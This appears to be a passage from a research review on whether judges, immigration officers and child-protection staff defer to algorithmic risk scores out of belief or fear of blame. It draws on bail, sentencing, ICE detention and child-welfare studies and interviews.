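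Judges may also have complied because the legislature had made its wishes clear. Some would have accepted its authority, and others might have been persuaded that too many people were in jail. The recommendation could also have changed judges' predictions. Albright notes that the risk levels rank defendants without giving the probability that any of them will offend. A judge who did not know what "moderate" meant could have inferred from the law that moderate-risk defendants were safer than they sounded. The prediction theory would then allow for a change in decisions, although it would not explain well why decisions changed for defendants whom judges already knew to be low-risk.

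Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal, and the anecdotes do not match Kentucky very closely. New York City judges told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, but a judge can more easily blame a binding law than a recommendation they can override in two words. A school therapist worried about letting someone go after an algorithm had labelled them high-risk, but Kentucky's law made no restrictive recommendations that a judge could fear contradicting.

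The law's effect also faded. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, evaluated the law using more than one million criminal cases. Bail setting changed significantly at first, but judges gradually returned to their previous habits. If the law protected judges from blame in 2011, it should have kept protecting them, unless they found it a weaker excuse than they had hoped. If the initial change came from a burst of attention to a new policy, it would be expected to fade. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) also reports very wide variation in how closely judges in Kentucky and Virginia followed recommendations. Kentucky's law offered all its judges the same excuse, so they must have differed in how much they needed it or in something other than blame.

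Stevenson found only a small increase in the number of people released before trial. Lenient bail does not always change whether a defendant is released, because some can pay money bail and others may stay in jail for other reasons. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. Releasing more people will usually lead to some increase of this kind, so these increases do not show whether the judges' earlier caution was justified or defensive.

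The Kentucky case is therefore good evidence that a recommendation can change judges' decisions without changing what they know about a defendant, but much weaker evidence that this happens because the recommendation protects them from blame.

### The immigration detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) later removed a lenient recommendation, the opposite of what Kentucky had done. The agency decides whether to detain people while their deportation cases are pending. In January 2013 it launched a nationwide tool called the Risk Classification Assessment, which reformers hoped would reduce unnecessary detention.

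Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, describe how the immigration detention tool worked. An officer interviewed the person, and the program combined the answers with criminal and immigration records. It then rated danger to the public and failure to appear ("flight risk") as low, medium or high. It used the two ratings to produce one of four outputs: detain without bond, detain with the option of release on bond, release, or leave the decision to a supervisor. Where a statute made detention mandatory, the tool recommended detention regardless of the ratings.

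The officer could disagree but had to give reasons. A supervisor then reviewed the recommendation and the officer's comments and made the final decision. A Kentucky judge can override a recommendation without anyone's approval, whereas an ICE officer who wants to release someone has to persuade a supervisor.

ICE removed the tool's lenient recommendations in two steps. Hausman (2020), in *Declaration of David Hausman*, analysed more than 20,000 New York decisions for a lawsuit and found that the tool last recommended bond on 13 February 2015 and last recommended release on 5 June 2017. According to the ABA Journal, the Department of Homeland Security said it had removed "release" to bring the tool into line with an executive order that called for an end to "catch and release". An ICE spokesperson said the tool could still recommend bond, but in New York it had not done so for more than two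 years.

Staff could still offer bond after the tool stopped recommending it, but they almost entirely stopped doing so. The New York office made 559 people eligible for bond in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016. But the February 2015 revision also changed the flight-risk score to depend mainly on when a person had entered the country and little on family and community ties, so recent arrivals could no longer get a low rating.

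### When "release" disappeared

In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) studied the June 2017 change across the agency by comparing decisions made just before and just after it. This method, called regression discontinuity in time, assumes that the people in custody were otherwise much the same. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Although recommendations to detain became much more common, officers overrode them only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided on release.

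The liability theory would predict this. By July, officers who released someone could no longer point to the tool to justify it, as they often could in May. But ICE had changed the flight-risk scores at the same time, and Hausman could not measure the two effects separately. Officers who believed the new scores would have detained more people even if they weren't worried about blame. The revised tool also referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and it recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. Albright cites the same overlap between predictions and recommendations as the reason for studying Kentucky.

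Judging by the New York records, deference is probably not the whole explanation. Before the change, the tool recommended release for 69% of people with low ratings for both danger and flight, and ICE released 40% of them. Afterwards, ICE released 3% of people with the same ratings. Staff who were only adjusting their estimates to the scores would have had no reason to detain nearly everyone with low ratings for both.

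ICE also detained people whom the tool had not recommended detaining. In 2018 the tool rated 163 people in New York as low-risk on both counts. It recommended detention for only 19 of them and referred the other 144 to a supervisor without a recommendation. ICE detained 158 of the 163 without bond, so at least 139 of those 144 stayed in custody. Supervisors may have been reluctant to release people without a recommendation to cite, but they may equally have understood that the government no longer wanted people released.

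In February 2017, before the software changed, Homeland Security told enforcement staff to treat all immigration violations alike, regardless of risk. Koulish and Evans found that New York supervisors' overrides for people with a low danger rating then rose from about 15% in February to almost 40% in May. Overrides dropped in June, once supervisors had no release recommendations left to reject. A steady trend like this cannot explain the sudden fall that Hausman found, so the new software probably had its own effect. But staff could easily have read the new software as an order from above, and following an order is different from reacting to losing the cover of a release recommendation. Hausman suggests that officers' lack of independence may be why they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain.

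### Officers who disagreed with the tool

For years, ICE officers had disagreed with low danger ratings more often than with high ones. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, in which officers recorded whether they disagreed with the tool. With an early version of the tool, they disagreed with 32.6% of low ratings and 17.8% of high ones. With the version used from 2015 to 2016, they disagreed with 20.3% and 1.7%, respectively.

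Part of the gap came from differences between the cases. Koulish and Calvo used a statistical decomposition to estimate how much of it could be explained by measured features, such as a person's flight risk and the office's caseload. In the later version, these features accounted for 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points. Koulish and Calvo attribute the other 9.9 to "punitive bias", but this remainder also includes anything the records missed, such as an officer's impression from the interview.

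They suggest that officers may fear a public outcry if they release the wrong person. Officers did disagree more with low danger ratings than with low flight-risk ratings, which fits this explanation because a released detainee who commits a crime causes an officer more trouble than one who disappears. But a violent crime is also worse than a missed hearing, so justified caution would produce the same difference.

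The timing of the dissent also suggests a political motive. On Monday 26 September 2016, the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. Officers had been disagreeing with about 26% of low danger ratings that autumn, but the rate rose to 43.5% on Tuesday and 53.1% on Wednesday. These daily figures are rough because there were only about 115 such ratings a day. Still, detainees had not suddenly become more dangerous, and a bad release had probably not become more damaging to an officer overnight. Officers may have been using the dissent box to protest against the Obama administration, which had introduced the tool to make detention less harsh. The gap between low and high ratings also widened as the 2012 and 2016 elections approached. Fear could explain that pattern too, because a crime by a released detainee attracts more attention during a campaign.

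Meanwhile, ICE spent years adjusting the tool to match officers' decisions. It judged the tool partly by how often staff overrode it. In January 2014 headquarters told field offices that it was giving criminal records more weight and expected supervisors to need fewer overrides as a result. Fewer people then received low danger ratings. By 2016 the tool had gone through 19 versions. Officers' near-total acceptance of high ratings is therefore poor evidence of either deference or fear.

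## Judges' overrides in US court records

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges released 54% of the defendants whom the risk tool rated most dangerous and recommended detaining. Of those it recommended releasing, 12% stayed in jail. Judges who feared blame for contradicting a risk score would seldom have released the defendants it rated most dangerous.

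The tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detaining anyone with a new-arrest score of 6 and releasing everyone else, often with check-ins by phone or in person. Judges receive a report with the scores, the recommendation and case details. They usually decide before the hearing, which tends to last less than five minutes.

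The two override rates apply to groups of very different sizes. Only about 16% of defendants had a recommendation to detain, so the 54% rate amounts to roughly 9 in every 100 cases. The 12% rate, for everyone else, amounts to about 10 in every 100. Upward overrides were therefore slightly more common than downward ones, and the overall release rate was 83%, almost exactly the rate the tool recommended. If judges had ignored the tool and detained 17% of defendants at random, they would have overridden 83% of detention recommendations and 17% of release recommendations. Some of the gap between 54% and 12% therefore results from the low overall detention rate.

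Override rates also depend on where the designers put the cut-off. If a score of 5 had also led to a recommendation of detention, every release at that score would have counted as a downward override, and no detention there would have counted as an upward one. Judges did respond to the actual cut-off, and release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed. But the score on the report also changes from 5 to 6 at that point, so the drop could come from belief in the score, fear of contradicting it, or both. Albright had to deal with the same overlap in Kentucky.

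Some of the downward overrides were not very lenient. Angelova and colleagues count defendants as released if they pay money bail and as detained if they cannot. So a judge who sets a high bail for someone with a score of 6 counts as having overridden the tool if the defendant's family finds the money. Among all released defendants, 37% had financial conditions.

Judges also have information that the tool lacks. In about 8% of cases, a pretrial officer recommended departing from the tool's advice, nearly always towards detention. In one sample report, the tool recommended release with check-ins for a homeless defendant charged with endangering the welfare of children. The officer disagreed, citing a threat to others, signs of mental illness and the defendant's existing pretrial release for similar charges. A judge who detained this defendant would override the tool but follow the officer,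 whose note gives the judge both information and protection from blame.

### The same pattern without a recommendation

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, shows that a gap between override rates can reveal little. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. Staff calculated risk scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only when the case number ended in an even digit. The scores came from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. A local formula then recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a promise to return that requires no payment.

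Court commissioners, who handle first appearances in the county, made the decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes "the same human judge" deciding with and without the printout, but *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) refers to commissioners in the plural. The published averages are not broken down by commissioner.

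Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the early part of the trial. Their counts give these rates:

| | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Formula recommended a signature bond, commissioner set cash bail | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Formula recommended cash bail, commissioner gave a signature bond | 57% (195 of 344) | 48% (162 of 335) |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% (659 of 943) | 76% (716 of 948) |

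When staff withheld the printout, commissioners could neither follow nor defy the recommendation. Yet their decisions differed from it 15% and 57% of the time, close to the 12% and 54% in the mid-Atlantic city. A court can therefore produce this pattern even if its officials neither defer to a score nor fear contradicting one. In Dane County, the gap between the two rates partly reflects a strict formula, which recommended cash bail in 36% of cases. Commissioners set it in about 25%, whether or not they had the printout.

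The printout raised judges' agreement with the formula by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. It changed about 8 decisions in every 100 when the formula recommended cash bail, the more restrictive option, and about 3 in every 100 when it recommended a signature bond. That difference could easily be chance, and there was also less disagreement to remove in the signature-bond cases. As a share of the original disagreement, the printout removed 15% in cash-bail cases and 23% in signature-bond cases. Neither comparison is good evidence that judges rely more on one kind of recommendation than the other.

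Imai and colleagues found what they call suggestive evidence that the printout made decisions more lenient for women at all levels of risk and stricter for men with high scores. The data included only 400 women.

The final results showed the effect on decisions more clearly. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations, in both directions. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. Most of the difference came from people being given bail of $500 or less instead. A commissioner might set a small bail because they half believe the score, or because they want to be seen to have acted on it.

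### Outcomes that detention hides

Researchers cannot count mistaken overrides directly, because they cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. This is the *selective labels problem*. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 people. Judges detain 12 of them and release the other 88, of whom 12 are later rearrested. Following the tool would have led to between 12 and 24 rearrests, depending on how many of the detained people would have been rearrested if released. Researchers cannot assume that the detained people resemble the released ones, because judges presumably had reasons for detaining them.

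A randomised trial avoids part of the problem. In Dane County, the groups with and without a printout should contain nearly the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Suppose that share is 700 in every 1,000. If commissioners give signature bonds to 520 of those 700 without the printout and 540 with it, the printout has prevented 20 needless bail decisions, even though nobody can tell which of the people given bail would have behaved well on a signature bond.

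Using this reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in missed harm, needless bail or total errors, whether the harm was a missed court date, a new crime or a violent crime. In the full trial, the rates of these three harms also did not change significantly, nor did the number of days people spent in jail before their cases ended. Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores may have been poor at separating high-risk people from low-risk ones in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If the scores were that weak, commissioners had little to gain by believing them, although they may not have known this.

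Judges in the mid-Atlantic city saw a risk score in every case, so Angelova and colleagues had no cases without scores for comparison. They relied instead on the court's rota, in which about 60 judges took turns staffing a court that was always open. Among people arrested at the same time and place, judges were assigned largely at random, as in Rambachan's New York study.

If one judge released everybody with a score below some cut-off, that judge's cases would show the whole group's misconduct rate, meaning the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested. Where no judge was quite so lenient, Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. For all defendants, this gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7%. The estimate depends on the line staying straight, but the most lenient judges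 released over 95% of defendants, so the line does not have to extend far.

Researchers can learn much more from the data by using the rota. Without it, they would have only best-case and worst-case guesses about the detained defendants, and the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

### Strictness and skill

A judge may override a tool because they want to release more or fewer people than its designers do, or because they disagree about who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues separate these reasons by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the researchers compare that group with the 80% the tool ranks as safest. The two groups will be identical if the judge agrees with the ranking and only wants a different cut-off. If the judge's group has a higher misconduct rate, the judge has chosen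 less accurately than the tool.

By this measure, about 90% of judges did worse than the tool. Misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher on average, an increase of 15%. The study also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but this figure is much less certain because its standard error is 14 points.

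Among the defendants judges released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested. The estimated rate if judges had released everyone is slightly lower, at 14.7%. Releasing everyone would still have increased total misconduct, from about 13 to about 15 defendants per 100, because judges released only 83 of every 100.

In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the formula in every case would cause more needless bail than the commissioners' own decisions did. This finding and Angelova and colleagues' results can both be true, because a tool can rank defendants well and still recommend too much restriction. Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed the formula at its own strict cut-off, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness before making their comparison.

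Holding the release rate constant removes differences in strictness, and with them some of the evidence about fear of blame. If fear makes a judge stricter with everyone, it lowers the judge's release rate, so the comparison doesn't detect it. If a judge is afraid of releasing only certain people, such as those whose crimes would make the news, the fear changes how the judge ranks people and looks like poor prediction.

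Angelova and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis with other definitions of misconduct. The results were similar when they counted only violent rearrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. Most judges therefore did not achieve fewer serious crimes in exchange for more missed court dates, though they may have been trying to.

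The study divides judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group to see what the better judges did differently. It uses a generous standard, counting judges as high-skill unless there is at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the tool. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and at similar scores, so the better judges were not simply deferring to it more. Both groups also used the information available to the tool in much the same way.

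The two groups used other information differently. Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although these facts barely predicted misconduct. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, although that charge did predict misconduct. A judge who mainly feared bad publicity would probably do the reverse.

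Low-skill judges also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often at the same risk score. High-skill judges required supervision about 13 points more often and imposed drug or alcohol conditions about 9 points more often. Better prediction may not fully explain the high-skill judges' results, because supervision and treatment may have kept some of the people they released out of trouble.

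Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference to judges' performance, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. In a survey of 28 of them, high-skill judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

### Young defendants in Virginia

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges who pass sentences have other aims as well, including punishment.

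Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the effect of these other aims in Virginia, where judges received risk scores when sentencing people for non-violent felonies. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But judges were systematically more lenient with young defendants than their scores indicated. Youth raises the score because young people reoffend more often. Courts have also long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame. A judge could therefore believe that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still choose a short sentence.

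Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to rely on it less over time. Judges may have decided that the tool was not much help, or noticed that nobody criticised them for ignoring a score.

### Motives behind an override

The overrides in the mid-Atlantic city are hard to reconcile with a general fear of contradicting high scores. Judges released roughly 3,300 defendants despite a recommendation to detain them. The study's figures imply that about 29% of this group missed court or were rearrested, twice the rate among defendants released in line with a recommendation. Judges repeatedly took that risk, although money bail may have made some of these releases easier to defend. The overrides are less informative about the 46% of cases in which the defendant stayed in jail as recommended, since judges might have detained some of those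 defendants without a score.

Angelova and colleagues also examined how judges behaved after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that defendant. Over the next four shifts, the judge who heard the case released other defendants 5.4 percentage points less often, though the effect had disappeared by the fourth shift. Low-skill judges accounted for the drop, and high-skill judges hardly changed. Release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants but by less than 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct among the people released did not detectably change.

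The study interprets this as an overreaction to a vivid event, which briefly makes violence seem more likely than it is. Fear of blame could also cause a short-lived drop, since the case reminds judges what can happen after a release. But the extra detentions were concentrated among low-risk defendants, whose release judges could have defended by citing the tool's recommendation. If judges mainly feared contradicting the tool, the drop should have been larger among defendants it had recommended detaining. The timing and pattern fit a change in beliefs somewhat better than fear of blame, though a judge shaken by a homicide might not find a recommendation very reassuring.

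In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and report that judges often override them. One reason may be that the scores predict only moderately well. In studies of six pretrial tools, a randomly chosen person who went on to misbehave had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not about 64% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A judge with useful information about a case can sensibly override such a score. The modest average effects also make it unlikely that most judges either trust the scores completely or are too afraid to contradict them, but milder forms of such trust or fear remain possible.

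Even the Dane County trial could not separate deference to the risk score from fear of blame, because the prosecutor and the defence lawyer could see the same printout as the commissioner.

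## What judges say about risk scores in interviews

Court records show what judges decided, and some researchers have tried to learn why by asking them. If a judge detains a defendant and explains, "The score was high," the judge may have believed the score and changed their mind about the defendant. They may have already decided to detain because of the charge, and mentioned the score because it sounded objective. Or they may have wanted to release the defendant but feared contradicting a number that both lawyers could see. In the second case, the judge would have made the same decision without the score, unless they would not have dared to detain the defendant without it as an excuse.

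### Judges in four large courts

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban counties in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West of the United States. They made up 44% of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings there, a high share given that judges are usually reluctant to take part in research. The interviews took place on Zoom between July 2022 and July 2023, lasted 52 minutes on average, and used open questions such as "when do you find risk scores more or less useful?" Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and watched 50 hours of bond hearings in the Midwest county.

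Esthappan first expected judges either to welcome risk scores or to dismiss them, but most did neither. For the final coding, Esthappan therefore sorted passages by whether the judge was describing bureaucratic, legal or political pressure. Within each group, Esthappan coded the tensions judges felt, their views of the scores and what they did with them. Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores when doing so eased one of these pressures and ignored them otherwise. The coding has no separate category for belief or fear, so the quotations are better evidence of judges' motives than the themes are.

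The bureaucratic pressure was lack of time, since a hearing typically lasted about five minutes. A judge whom Esthappan calls Williams doubted some of the data behind the scores because defendants had supplied it, but found the scores useful when they were "either really high or really low". That sounds like deference at both ends of the scale. Judge Brown said that when he had no time to read a file, he used the score to predict what the prosecutor would ask for.

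Judges were under legal pressure to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions. Judge Garcia said she ignored a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because it reflected a long criminal history. She also distrusted low scores in cases involving guns with extended magazines, which the tool did not take into account. Months later, Esthappan watched her interrupt a public defender who was citing a client's low score in such a case. She detained the man and said that the charge outweighed the score. Her behaviour matched her account, and she evidently was not afraid to contradict a low score in public.

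### Fear of the newspaper

Judges spoke openly about their fear of blame. Judge Jones's "worst nightmare" was to release someone on a lower bond "and then they go and hurt someone". Judges in the South county, who stand for re-election, had a rule named after the local newspaper. Judge Ryan explained it as "not wanting to end up in the newspaper tomorrow" because of today's decision. Many judges said that public scrutiny made them worry more about releasing high-risk defendants, and Esthappan found no similar accountability for detaining low-risk ones.

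These remarks are good evidence that judges fear failing to prevent harm, but weaker evidence that risk scores add to that fear, because neither Jones nor Ryan mentioned a score. Blame can also affect judges in other ways. Judge Anderson worried about protesters on her lawn and accusations of racism, which could as easily follow a harsh decision as a lenient one. Judge Thomas did not mind criticism of his decisions but hated the idea of seeming inattentive, so he prepared more thoroughly.

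Esthappan argues that judges face political consequences if they release someone against a score and the person is rearrested, but none for being harsher than the score suggests. On this account, scores help judges justify punitive conditions. However, the clearest admission in the article concerns leniency. Judge Hall said that judges sometimes "use it as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want", such as setting a bond when the victim wants the defendant locked up. Hall may also have believed the score, but he was describing how judges use it as cover for making release easier.

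Judges in the Midwest county also used set phrases. Most hearings that Esthappan observed began with the announcement "The decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment". When judges departed from a score, they usually said they were doing so "despite the" score, then gave a brief moral assessment of the case. If a few stock words are enough to excuse an override, judges cannot be very afraid to contradict a score, at least until something goes wrong.

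### A tool that judges ignored

Pennsylvania's judges had much less to say about their tool, the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people about it, including 15 criminal court judges from five counties. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected their decision.

The tool, which courts began using in July 2020, adds up points for factors such as age and previous convictions. Its designers had planned to show judges the score and how it compared with other people's. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission removed both. Judges now see a small box on a form that reads "Additional Information" if the person is low-risk or high-risk, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a pre-sentence report, which is meant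 to help the judge identify people suited to an alternative to prison.

Judges most often said that the tool was useless to them. They already had settled habits about when to order reports, and nearly half thought the reports themselves unhelpful, since in many counties a judge could get the same information by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep someone in jail for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so". Other judges had never noticed the box. One could not believe that the county had such a tool and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview. Metz, Monahan and colleagues (2019), in *Risk and Resources*, found similar ignorance in Virginia, where some judges did not know what the state's sentencing tool was for, though others embraced it.

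Pennsylvania judges also objected on principle. About half worried that a formula would overlook a defendant's humanity, some suspected racial bias, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But these concerns mostly came up later, when Pruss asked about them, and several of the judges who raised them liked other risk tools. Pruss therefore attributes the tool's failure more to how the state designed and introduced it than to distrust of algorithms.

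None of these reasons is fear of blame, but judges had little to fear from this tool. The same label covers the safest and the most dangerous defendants, so a newspaper could not use the form to show that a judge had ignored a high score. The label also recommends paperwork, not a prison sentence. Pruss's interview guide has no questions about criticism or publicity. The study is good evidence that judges do not automatically defer to a tool, but it provides little evidence about how the same judges would treat a visible score of 6 out of 6.

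### Officers who override the tool first

The first person to override a recommendation is often a pretrial officer rather than a judge. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, mainly officers and supervisors, with only one judge. Of these, 48 worked in Virginia, where pretrial officers interview defendants in jail, calculate a score and send the court a recommendation. Officers may override the tool's recommendation if they give a written reason. State guidelines recommend overrides in no more than 15% of cases, but an officer can get round the limit by describing aggravating details without recording a formal override.

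Some officers said plainly that they were protecting themselves. One declined to recommend bond for people accused of child sex offences, "based just on the optics of the charge", although these defendants usually had no criminal record. Another always advised against bond in rape cases, saying "I don't want it to come back on me". This officer preferred to leave the risk to the judge: "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me".

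This is the closest anyone in these interviews comes to admitting defensive caution, and the fear led the officers to contradict the tool, because a recommendation to release did not protect them enough from blame. Prosecutors had blamed officers personally for such recommendations, and one agency responded by printing a disclaimer on every report that the software generated the recommendation and that it did not reflect the views of staff. Even so, neither officer said that release would have been the right choice. They may also have thought the defendants were dangerous, or that the possible harm was bad enough to justify detention.

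Other officers made the same kind of override for different reasons. One recommended jail for homeless people who used heroin daily because she thought they would otherwise be rearrested or die. Some changes described in the interviews don't appear in override statistics. When a defendant was close to the line between recommendations, one officer would re-enter the answers on employment and drug history to see whether the result changed, and sometimes kept the change.

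If some of the officers in Angelova and colleagues' study recommended detention to protect themselves, a judge who trusted their advice would have made more cautious decisions without being motivated by self-protection.

### Where interviews can mislead

People may not know why they decided as they did, and what the airline pilots wrote about fire warnings did not match what they had done. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, tried to get closer to the moment of decision by having eight state judges think aloud while they worked through invented bail cases. One judge reported relying mostly on the case details, but also described accepting the recommendation when a score was 1 or 6 and returning to the details when it was 3, 4 or 5. The judge's claim was therefore true only for scores in the middle of the scale.

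Another judge in that study thought the court had asked them to defer to the tool so that researchers could evaluate it, and followed it for that reason rather than out of belief or fear. Judges had learned in training, which one of the researchers attended, that they kept full discretion but that nobody could evaluate a tool they never followed. Interviews are good at finding unexpected motives like this one, which researchers comparing override rates would probably mistake for trust.

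Judges may also hide self-protective motives. They are supposed to decide on the law and the facts, so admitting to fear of bad publicity is embarrassing. Admitting to reliance on a machine may be embarrassing too, and Yacoby and colleagues suggest that judges play down a tool's influence to protect their sense of expertise. For *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges at three sites. Even enthusiasts considered the tool most useful for younger, less experienced colleagues and said it mainly confirmed what they themselves had already decided. In Pennsylvania, nine judges volunteered that judges dislike being told what to do, and none thought this applied to them. An admission such as Hall's is more informative than a denial, because people have little reason to invent an unflattering motive.

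Judges who are asked general questions describe typical cases, which can hide the unusual ones where fear matters most. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with risk scores, while 79% said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations. The gap might come from judges who follow recommendations without believing the scores. But judges can also reach the recommended decision independently, and a researcher cannot tell which happened from averages like these.

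The choice of questions can also shape the findings. Esthappan reports that judges in the Northwest and Midwest counties seemed more concerned about the political legitimacy of risk scores. But midway through the study, Esthappan had started asking judges in those two counties, and not the others, about controversial bail reforms, which may explain some of the difference. Interviews with volunteers also cannot establish how common a motive is. Pruss approached 86 judges to get 15 interviews, and some of those who declined said they did not know enough about the tool.

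### Questions that separate the motives

Asking judges about particular cases helps correct their general impressions. Pruss's interview guide included questions about a case in which the judge had followed the "Additional Information" label, one in which the judge had not, and one in which the tool had changed a sentence. Without such questions, the two judges who regularly consulted the tool would have seemed to be influenced by it. Interviewers would do better to choose the cases from court files, because judges are likely to remember the dramatic ones. For each case, they could ask how dangerous the defendant seemed before and after the judge saw the score, and only then ask about the decision. The answers could help distinguish deference from other responses to a score, such as "I thought he would be fine, but he was a six."

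A more direct question is what the judge would have done if nobody else could ever see the score. The judge should imagine still seeing it, because removing it would take away its information as well as the fear of blame.

But judges may struggle with such a question. Yacoby and colleagues showed eight judges how the recommendation would change if one fact about the defendant were different. The judges at first thought the change was real, and they largely ignored it once they understood it was hypothetical. A question about who can see the score might be easier because it leaves the defendant unchanged, but judges who are proud of their independence would still be tempted to say they would decide the same way.

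Researchers can compare what people say in interviews with what they do. Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, gave 298 judges, pretrial officers and lawyers written cases with a randomly assigned risk estimate of 30%, 40%, 50% or a range from 30% to 50%. Which estimate they saw made no difference to their decisions. In *Effects of Presentation of Pretrial Risk Probabilities on Pretrial Release Decisions*, apparently an account of the same project, Rodriguez adds that participants mentioned risk more often than almost any other consideration, but their appraisal of it did not affect their decisions.

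Real decisions are a better check on what judges say in interviews than invented cases are. In Pennsylvania, the sentencing commission's figures showed no change in how often judges ordered reports, which supports what judges told Pruss. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, combined a survey of Virginia judges with sentencing data and found that judges varied widely in both their attitudes to the state's tool and their use of it. To test an individual judge's account, a researcher would need to compare that judge's answers with the judge's decisions. DeMichele and colleagues could not do this even for whole courts, because their sites did not keep consistent records of how often judges followed the tool.

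Matching what judges say to what they decide would expose a judge who claims to ignore scores but follows them, though not one who claims to believe the scores but follows them out of fear. Recordings of people discussing a case before they decide, such as those of child-protection meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at least capture their reasons before they know how the case will turn out.

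## Three field studies of scores in child protection

Three studies from 2026 examined similar risk scores in US child-protection agencies, and each found a different pattern of reliance. They also tracked what happened to the children afterwards. Unlike override rates, these outcomes help show whether extra restrictions after a high score protected anyone.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Staff access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for lower-risk children.

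Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial with 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties over 17 months from November 2020. Staff investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the risk score, and in both cases the share was roughly the same at high and low scores. Yet hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores staff could see when discussing the reports.

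In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) analyzed about 130,000 observations from a large western county, each covering one child on one report. They conclude that access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk referrals but not of higher-risk ones, and that this effect weakened over time.

| | Northampton County | Colorado county | Western county |
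|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which cases need closer scrutiny | Whether to investigate a report | Whether to close a report, assess the family informally or investigate formally |
| Who decided | Supervisors | Teams of about five, who had to agree | A supervisor and up to three caseworkers |
| What they saw | A risk score and the standard case records | A score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the household's highest most prominent | A score from 1 to 20 with a colour and a risk category |
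| Comparison | Random access to the score | Random access, household by household | Morning sessions, which could display the score, and afternoon sessions, which could not |

### How much a high score reveals

The Colorado and western tools predict whether the agency will remove a child from home within two years. Both rely mostly on the household's past contact with child protection, and neither uses the report that has just come in. A child can therefore score 20 even when the new report describes nothing that state law counts as abuse. A child with no history can get a low score even when the caller describes sexual abuse, which the agency must investigate. Colorado teams could already look up nearly everything the model used, so the score gave them a summary rather than new facts.

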